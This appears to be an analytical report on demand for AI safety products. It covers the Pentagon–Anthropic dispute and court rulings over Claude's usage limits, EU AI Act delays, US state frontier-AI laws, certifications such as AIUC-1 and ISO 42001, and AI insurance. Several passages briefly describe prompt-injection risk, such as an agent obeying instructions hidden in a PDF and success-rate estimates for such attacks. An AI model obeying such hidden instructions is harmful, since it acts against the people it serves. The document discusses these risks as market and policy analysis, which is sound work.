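The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the department had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Officials also feared that Claude might fail when they needed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memorandum citing Anthropic's ability to change guardrails and model weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

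Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. The concern is serious because "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, and an officer planning an operation wouldn't want to discover halfway through that the vendor defines it differently.

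Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where one mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was written before AI could combine scattered data about millions of people, so "lawful" didn't rule out much. It also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that dropping the limits would go against the company's founding purpose.

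The reliability argument is easier to accept from a seller, because a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. The surveillance-law argument is more political, and a government can reasonably answer that Congress should settle the question. Still, neither argument forced the Pentagon to keep Anthropic as a supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors.

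#### What the government did, and the two court rulings

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In early March, the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged both labels in court on 9 March. It estimated that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

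The California case concerned the narrower law. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into the deployed systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin also considered it significant that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic just after declaring it a danger. But the ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

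The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label under the broader law, from 2018, on 25 September by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. The court also thought Anthropic's lack of a kill switch mattered little, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever.

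Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering sabotage and deception, because the words around it in the law are about such acts. In her view, a company that openly states its limits in a contract is doing something very different. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Lin's ruling has set aside the other label, but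 the one under the 2018 law stays in force until the full court acts.

A court victory may not bring the Pentagon back as Anthropic's customer. By September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Lin noted that the government and Anthropic were still holding other talks about using the company's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

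#### What the dispute means for sellers of safety

Buyers rarely explain why they reject a supplier, so this dispute is unusually good evidence on whether safety decides a sale. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because its limits were too strict, and competitors without such limits took over the work, which is the opposite of what sellers of safety products hope for.

Few other buyers are likely to copy the Pentagon. A bank, for example, has no military use for its customer-service agent, and it wants the agent's refund limit to hold. The Pentagon didn't object to security checks, and GSA wants vendors to tell it when they weaken their guardrails. Both agencies seem to welcome protections that keep a model accurate and secure for the government, but to resist those that let a vendor decide what the government may do. That distinction causes fewer problems for sellers of monitoring or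 evaluations than for a developer with a strict usage policy.

The appeals court's reasoning could nonetheless affect developers that have never dealt with weapons, because all developers shape their models' behaviour through training and most have rules about acceptable use. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military contracts has a reason to drop any limit the Pentagon might dislike before negotiations begin. Nobody outside the company would then see that a safety limit had threatened its chances of a contract.

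## The EU AI Act and US state laws as reasons to buy

Governments can also create demand for AI safety products by passing laws. The EU's AI Act will require many companies to test, log and document their AI systems. But most of these companies will be allowed to check their own compliance, and in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 or later. Laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main duties on perhaps ten developers, and only Illinois will require them to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028.

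### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people's credit (European Commission, *AI Act*). The bank's customer-service agent would not be high-risk if it only answered questions and refunded small fees. A bank in the EU would mainly have to make sure customers knew they were talking to a machine, a rule that took effect in August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But if the agent also decided who could have an overdraft, it would be judging creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use.

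The vendor would then be the "provider" and have most of the duties. This includes American vendors, because the Act, as amended, covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Duty | What the vendor would have to do | Products that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (Articles 9 and 15) | Test the agent before sale against limits it has set in advance, and protect it against attacks such as manipulated inputs | Evaluation, red teaming, guardrails |
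| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Make the agent record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Monitoring |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let the bank's staff understand, override and stop the agent | Software that supervises agents |
| Documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Describe the design, data and test results, and keep the file for ten years | Governance software |
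| Quality management (Article 17) | Have written procedures for design, testing, incidents and contact with authorities | Governance software, certificates |

As the "deployer", the bank would have to follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, watch how the agent performs and keep its own logs. Before using the agent for credit decisions, it would also have to assess the possible effects on customers' fundamental rights.

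The Act doesn't require anyone to buy a product for any of this. A vendor could comply using its own engineers, a spreadsheet and the free version of Promptfoo. The EU also plans to give away some of what governance vendors sell. The Commission's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire, including an automated tool, for the fundamental rights assessment. By September 2027, the Commission has to publish a template for monitoring AI systems after they are sold. Smaller companies will get a simplified form for their technical documentation.

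The Act could help more with the bank's earlier problem of having no contract with the model developer. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amends the Act to add fines for breaking this rule. A small vendor could then cite the law when asking a large developer for test results.

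The same article also requires the original provider of an AI system to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing if another company turns the system into a high-risk one. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be used that way.

### Most companies may assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and education, the provider does this itself. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its development process matches the documentation. Authorities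 can inspect the documentation later and impose fines, but no outsider has to approve the system before it is sold.

The vendor could therefore sell the overdraft agent with only its own declaration as evidence. A bank that wants stronger evidence has to ask for it in the contract.

Of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. These systems identify people remotely, sort them by physical traits or try to recognise their emotions. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that providers can assess their own systems only if they fully apply official standards. Otherwise a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority, must examine the system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires this body to examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and to keep checking the quality management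 system afterwards.

AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. Many of these products already need a notified body, so the AI Act adds work for organisations that hospitals and manufacturers know. Young AI safety companies could sell tests to manufacturers, but they can't issue the certificates unless they become notified bodies.

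The 2026 amendments also clarify that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by following standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also follows standards (or Commission specifications) that cover all the AI requirements. Most of those AI standards don't exist yet. If they are still missing when the rules apply, notified bodies will get more business than lawmakers intended.

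### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before many of the duties would have begun.

| Rules | Old date | New date |
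|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other older systems may never have to comply. If a vendor sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date in December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early. But AI products change often, and it isn't clear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. A vendor that wanted to stay exempt might have to keep using an outdated model, which customers would dislike and could be less safe.

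The EU's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to turn them into something engineers can check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

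The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they assigned a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

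By late October 2026, only one of the standards had gained legal effect: EN 18286, on quality management, which has carried the presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, not how well its AI system behaves, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 can require the overdraft agent's vendor to have a testing procedure, but it doesn't set a limit on wrong decisions. The standards on matters such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still in development.

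EN 18286 gives certifiers something new to sell. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) argues that older management standards, including the AI standard ISO 42001, leave out duties such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. BSI has an interest in saying so because it sells standards and certification, but the gap is real, since ISO 42001 wasn't written for the Act.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has merely bought itself time. This seems right about the high-risk duties, most of which survive. The Commission had originally proposed linking the new dates to the arrival of standards and guidance, but the dates are now fixed. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will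 have to change the law again.

### European rules that already apply

The delay didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, which explicitly includes adversarial testing, or red teaming. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when developers can't find a qualified one. This is probably the closest EU law comes to requiring the kind of work that METR and Apollo Research do. But it affects few developers, and the European Parliament's researchers note that following the code doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a standard would.

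The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to systems built for this purpose, and to general image generators if users can foreseeably produce such material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list examples of safeguards in the regulation's introduction, including "runtime prompt guardrails", content filters and training a model to refuse.

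Providers may not legally offer image or video generators in the EU without safeguards, and those that do face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Providers therefore need test results as well as a filter, and they have to keep up as filters improve. A developer can still build the filter itself or use a free one, so it's hard to tell how much of this demand will reach companies that sell guardrails.

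The ban does not affect the bank's agent, which writes text and moves money. No comparable EU rule requires the vendor to protect the agent against instructions hidden in a PDF.

### Model clauses for public buyers

Public authorities in the EU can put similar duties in their contracts now instead of waiting until 2027. A group of procurement specialists supported by the Commission wrote model clauses for buying AI and updated them in March 2025. The clauses are based on terms that the city of Amsterdam developed for buying algorithms.

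The full version of the clauses covers high-risk systems and largely restates the Act's duties as contractual obligations to the buyer. The supplier must manage risks, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and allow the buyer to audit the system. A lighter version covers other systems. A city that bought a customer-service agent with these clauses could demand evidence that the law wouldn't require.

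The clauses are specific and ready to put in a contract, so they would do well on the first test for a standard requirement. But authorities can leave them out, change them or use them without telling anyone, which makes their influence hard to measure. Amsterdam's terms show that at least one large public buyer wanted such conditions before the Act existed, but not that suppliers have lost contracts by refusing them.

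### Three state laws for about ten developers

The three US state laws target companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act and then Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

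| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| What developers publish | Safety framework and reports on new models | Safety framework and reports on new models | Safety framework and reports on new models |
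| Usual deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |

A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In Illinois, developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report an incident within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers can do nearly all of this with their own staff. California asks large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any, though the disclosure may embarrass a company that used none.

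The audit is therefore the only service a covered developer will have to buy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audits "compliance audits", which suggests auditors will mostly check whether a developer follows its own framework and the law. If so, a developer with a weak framework might pass easily.

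The thresholds leave few customers for these audits. A developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach, and it and its affiliates must have combined annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly qualify, and xAI, Microsoft and Amazon probably do or soon will. A few large Chinese companies could raise the number to about ten if the law applies to them. Safe Superintelligence would fall below the revenue threshold no matter how much computing power it used, because it has no product.

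If ten developers each paid $5 million a year for mandatory audits, about what METR wanted for one of its main lines of work, the total would be $50 million. That is less than White Circle raised in its December round, and about 1% of the $5.5 billion that New Market Pitch estimates the whole AI safety market will reach in 2026. Even at $20 million each, the audits would make up less than 4% of the market. If New York and California copied the requirement, they would add few customers, because their laws would cover the same developers. One audit might also satisfy all three states.

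The penalties are small too. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the hypothetical price above, skipping the audit and paying one fine would cost a developer less than the audit. Bad publicity and trouble with the state's attorney general are probably better reasons to comply.

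A federal law could also override the audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 before anyone performs an audit. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 anyway, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

### Do these laws sell products?

Sellers often use the laws to market to customers that the laws don't cover. In *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), Airia, which sells governance software, acknowledges that the law directly applies only to a narrow set of large developers, but predicts that the duties will "flow downstream through contracts and procurement" to everyone else. Carahsoft, which resells technology to governments, wrote its sheet *Illinois SB 315* for its state, local and education business, although the law directly covers only frontier developers with $500 million in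 revenue, which excludes schools and cities.

Airia's prediction could come true from 2028 if the bank asked its vendor to use only models whose developers had passed the Illinois audit. But this would cost the vendor little, because the developer would already have paid for the audit. Neither the bank nor the vendor would have to buy the governance software that Airia recommends.

The European delay is a better test of whether regulation drives sales. New Market Pitch predicted in early 2026 that the August deadline would compress compliance budgets into 18 months and speed up demand in Europe, although the same page listed the proposal to postpone the deadline. If the deadline had been the main reason to buy, demand should have weakened once companies expected the delay, and weakened further when the delay became law.

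Investors and larger companies showed no sign of losing interest. Red Hat bought the guardrail company Chatterbox Labs in December 2025, less than a month after the proposal, and F5 launched guardrail and red-teaming products in January. After the delay became law in July, investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into start-ups that supervise AI agents, including White Circle in Paris.

This is good evidence that the August deadline didn't attract most of the money. It is weaker evidence about sales in Europe, because most of the funded companies are American, investors look many years ahead, and agent security was growing for reasons unrelated to the Act. A European company that mainly sells help with the Act's paperwork could have lost business while the rest of the category grew rapidly.

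Some buyers probably postponed spending. Clancy reports that EU banks welcomed the delay. Banks that use AI for credit scoring had been due to meet some of the duties in August. White & Case advises companies to update their compliance plans to fit the new dates. A bank that follows this advice may well move part of its 2026 budget to 2027, though it would need to start long before December 2027 if its suppliers' systems require changes.

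Vendors have adapted their pitches to the revised deadlines. Modulos, which sells governance software, published a chart of the new dates and stresses that public authorities' older systems must still comply by 2030. Pitches based on a legal deadline have to change whenever lawmakers move the date, but a bank whose AI agent can refund money has a reason to test it this year, whatever the legal deadline.

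## AIUC-1, ISO 42001 and insurance for AI

A certificate can make a safety practice a condition of sale even if no law requires it. Once most sellers in a market hold the same certificate, buyers can easily ask for it, and a seller without one has to explain why. This happened with SOC 2, the kind of security report that Goodfire obtained in May 2026. Two newer certificates could become standard for AI in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI systems, while AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent and is linked to an insurance policy.

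### How SOC 2 became a condition of sale

In the 1990s, companies that outsourced work such as payroll began asking suppliers for a report under SAS 70, an American auditing standard. Accountants had designed it for controls that affect customers' financial statements, but suppliers advertised it as proof of good security. Around 2011 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) replaced it with several reports, including SOC 2, which covers security.

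SOC 2 spread as companies moved their data to software suppliers' servers. Every customer wanted to know whether the data was safe, and a supplier could answer most of them with a single report. A vendor with 200 customers that spends ten hours a year on each one's security questionnaire would spend 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job, so even a report that covers half the questions saves a lot of work. From 2018, start-ups such as Vanta sold software that collects much of the evidence automatically, which made the audit affordable for small companies. By then many large buyers expected a report, and a vendor without one could have a sale delayed by months or lose it.

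In a SOC 2 report, the vendor describes its own controls and an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether they meet the AICPA's criteria. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If the vendor promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day, the auditor might check the records of 25 people who left. If two kept their access for a week, the report lists this as an exception, though the overall opinion may still be favourable.

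The report therefore shows that the vendor mostly did what it described, but not that nobody can break in. A buyer who only checks that a report exists will miss the exceptions.

SOC 2's success has put the quality of its reports under pressure. Here too, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint sells compliance services and gains if buyers distrust cheaper rivals, but Zeltser makes much the same complaint. The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2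 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### What an ISO 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to manage AI. To certify a company, an auditor first reads its documents, then checks through interviews and records whether the company follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

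If the vendor of the bank's customer-service agent applied for an ISO 42001 certificate, the auditor would start with what the certificate would cover, which might be the whole company or a single product. The vendor would have to show an AI policy approved by its managers, the names of the people responsible, and assessments of the risks and of how the agent could affect customers and society. The standard's annex also lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing, event logs and relations with suppliers. The vendor may leave out controls that don't apply, but must explain why.

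The auditor would then sample the vendor's records, and might ask for the test plan, results and launch approval for one release of the agent. Suppose the plan allows the agent to quote the wrong fee in up to 5% of answers, and the tests found that it did so in 4%. The auditor could question whether 5% fits the vendor's own risk assessment, but ISO 42001, like EN 18286, sets no limit on wrong answers. A vendor with a stricter limit of 1% could therefore fail because of careless records, even if this one passes.

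Kim and colleagues list ISO 42001 among the guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. The certificate adds an outside check, but only of the company's system for governing itself. That check is still of some use to the bank, since a vendor with good routines is more likely to catch its own mistakes.

The market for these certificates is young. The American accreditation body ANAB approved the first certifier in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that received its own approval the following May. Several large sellers of AI already hold them. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in late 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Microsoft's certificates cover Microsoft 365, as Om_Vaiti (2025) announced on the company's website. They also cover Security Copilot and the service through which Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and other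 developers, according to Enterprise AI World.

The bank's vendor can therefore build its agent on a certified company's model, but that company's certificate wouldn't cover what the vendor adds.

### Microsoft's rule for AI suppliers

Microsoft also requires evidence from its own suppliers, through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme. This is the clearest public example of a large buyer making AI assurance a condition of sale. Schellman, which audits suppliers for the programme, says AI requirements first appeared in version 10, for the 2025 fiscal year. It calls that version arguably the largest update since 2018.

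The current version of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), version 12 from March, requires every supplier of AI systems to declare each year that it meets Section K, the AI section of Microsoft's requirements, and to back this up with independent evidence. The supplier can either have an independent assessor check it against Section K or submit an ISO 42001 certificate. The rule applies to companies that develop AI systems, explicitly including large language models, and to those that only install or run them for Microsoft.

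Microsoft enforces the rule through its purchasing software. A supplier that misses the 90-day deadline gets a "Red" status, and Microsoft can't process new orders from it for work the programme covers. New suppliers can't start work until they comply, according to the programme's web page, *SSPA*. Few public rules block sales this automatically, but Microsoft doesn't publish how many suppliers it has turned away or whether the largest model developers get exceptions.

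Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) required ISO 42001 for "Sensitive Use" systems, such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Suppliers that relied on certificates also needed two others, on security and privacy. The 2026 guide drops the special rule for sensitive uses and accepts ISO 42001 alone for the AI section, although a supplier may still need the other certificates because of the data it handles. A vendor whose software decides on overdrafts would have needed ISO 42001 in 2025 but can now choose an assessment instead.

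The supplier picks and pays the assessor. The assessor's letter can't list any unmet requirements, so the supplier has to fix every problem before submitting it. This probably improves suppliers' practices, but Microsoft sees only letters from suppliers that passed and can't tell which ones barely passed. The guide accepts some SOC 2 reports for the security section but none for the AI section, so a SOC 2 report alone is no longer enough for a company that sells AI to Microsoft.

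Microsoft's rule meets the first three of the four tests for a standard requirement: it is in writing, it blocks orders, and it calls for independent evidence. It is still only one buyer's rule, although Microsoft has suppliers around the world. A vendor that gets a certificate to sell to Microsoft will show it to other customers, who may start to expect one from its competitors.

### AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself

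AIUC-1 requires someone outside the vendor to attack the agent, which neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched with a $15 million seed round (Fortune, 2025), wrote the standard and sells insurance linked to it. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

The standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes them from the point of view of a company that sells a certified customer-service agent, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the wording of some. Applied to the bank's agent, they might mean the following:

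| Area | What the vendor would have to prevent or provide |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | The agent shows one customer another's balance |
| Security | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a PDF |
| Safety | The agent gives risky advice to a customer in debt |
| Reliability | The agent invents a fee, or calls the refund tool when it shouldn't |
| Accountability | A named owner, logs and a plan for incidents |
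| Society | The agent helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon |

Certification takes four to ten weeks. The vendor and AIUC first agree which product the certificate will cover. An accredited auditor then collects evidence about policies and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, including attempts to make the product invent answers or call tools unsafely. The vendor fixes the problems found in testing, and AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman was the first auditor. BSI also offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba received full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026).

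An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, but it stays valid only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. This schedule suits AI products much better than a yearly audit, although a vendor could still replace the model the day after a test and run the new one for almost three months before the next test.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
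|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A vendor's security controls | How a company manages AI | A particular AI agent |
| Who writes the rules | AICPA | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Outside attacks on the agent | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Usual repetition | Yearly | Yearly checks, full audit every three years | Yearly audit, tests every three months |

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified product, a platform called aIQ Capture. It also named Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable among those already certified. KPMG's agent went through more than 900 tests, but the announcement doesn't include how many it failed, either at first or after repairs.

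Even if 150 of the 900 tests were prompt injections and the agent resisted them all, the success rate of these attacks could still be as high as 2% (3 / 150). At that rate, an attacker who can try a hundred times would have a good chance of getting through.

#### Who asks for it

Zeltser writes that the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified would be that buyers ask for it. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports that founders of AI start-ups had mixed reactions to the idea of another SOC 2 when AIUC launched. Demand is most likely to come from AIUC's consortium of security chiefs from large American companies, who help shape the standard. Schellman put the consortium's membership at more than 60 when the firm became an auditor, and KPMG's announcement puts it at more than 250. Members approve or block software purchases, but joining doesn't commit them to rejecting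 uncertified vendors. Under Microsoft's guide, AIUC-1 doesn't count as evidence for the AI section.

Two established organisations have made the certificate easier for buyers to ask for. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began to let certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, which buyers already use to look up cloud suppliers. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA joined AIUC in October in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). This could matter more than certifying additional start-ups, because thousands of vendors already pay an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report every year, and the firm can now suggest adding the AI tests.

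### Insurers exclude AI from some policies and add it to others

Until recently most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. If an AI system caused the kind of loss a policy covered, the insurer usually had to pay, even though it had never priced the risk. Insurers call this silent cover.

Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can use from January 2026. Two of them apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, damaged property, and harms such as libel or copyright infringement in advertising. One removes all of this cover for claims arising from generative AI, and the other removes only the part on libel and advertising. A third exclusion applies to separate policies for product liability.

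The exclusions would matter less to the bank than their breadth suggests, because general liability insurance seldom covers purely financial losses anyway. If the agent quoted the wrong overdraft rate or refunded money to a fraudster, the bank or its vendor would look to professional liability or cyber insurance. But if the agent's letter to the hotel falsely accused the hotel of fraud, the hotel could sue for libel, and either of the first two forms could leave the bank uninsured.

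There seems to be no public count of policies with these exclusions. Each insurer decides whether to use them, and may apply them to some customers but not others. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, but AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject such requests quickly. They also want governments to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit insurance for AI risks. Two of the co-authors work at AIUC, which would profit from such a rule.

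Other insurers are adding AI to their policies explicitly. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the specialist insurer extended its intellectual property policy in September, the latest step in a rollout that began in June. Expertise in insuring AI is still developing. The Risk & Insurance Education Alliance (2026) opened enrolment for a credential in AI insurance only in September. The following month, Insurance Journal's *EC-Council Acquires Cyber Insurance Academy, Expands AI Risk Education* (2026) reported that a training company was moving into the same field.

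#### What specialist cover asks for

Insurance policies written for AI tend to require evidence about the system. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering these policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It tests a model before insuring it, since the cover depends on having a measured error rate as a baseline. The policy can pay if performance falls well below that baseline, for example if a chatbot that answered 95% of questions correctly drops to 85%.

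AIUC uses its own certificate as the evidence. In February 2026 it issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, and that traditional insurers back it. Agent Certified (2026) reports that some insurers also recognise ISO 42001, and that certificates shorten the application. Agent Certified promotes its own certification method, so its report is weak evidence, but an insurer would prefer an outsider's findings to a vendor's promises.

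Cyber insurance shows how such questions can turn into requirements. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. Companies that had put off a second login step for years then introduced one quickly. AI insurers could get companies to adopt red teaming or refund limits in the same way, but only if enough companies want the insurance. Companies have deployed many agents without any insurance made for them, so Neely's claim that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one" goes too far.

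### How a tested control could lower a premium

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the claims it will have to pay and adding its costs and profit. Suppose the vendor of the bank's agent wants to insure it. The insurer estimates a 4% chance each year of a prompt injection that costs $1 million, which averages $40,000 a year. It expects other AI failures to add $20,000 a year, for a total of $60,000. If it wants claims to use up 60% of its premiums, it has to charge $100,000 a year ($60,000 / 0.6).

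The vendor then adds a guardrail and a strict limit on refunds. In a test with 500 attacks, the number that succeed falls by 80%, from 50 to 10. The insurer may not trust the test completely, because real attackers will adapt, so it could assume that the risk falls by only 40%, half the measured drop.

| | No tested control | Insurer trusts half the improvement | Insurer trusts all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
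| Expected claims from prompt injection | $40,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected claims from other failures | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Premium | $100,000 | $73,000 | $47,000 |

Suppose the tests and the certificate cost $40,000 a year. The saving covers that only if the insurer trusts most of the improvement. A vendor in the middle column would save $27,000, so it would need another reason to get certified, such as a customer who insists on it.

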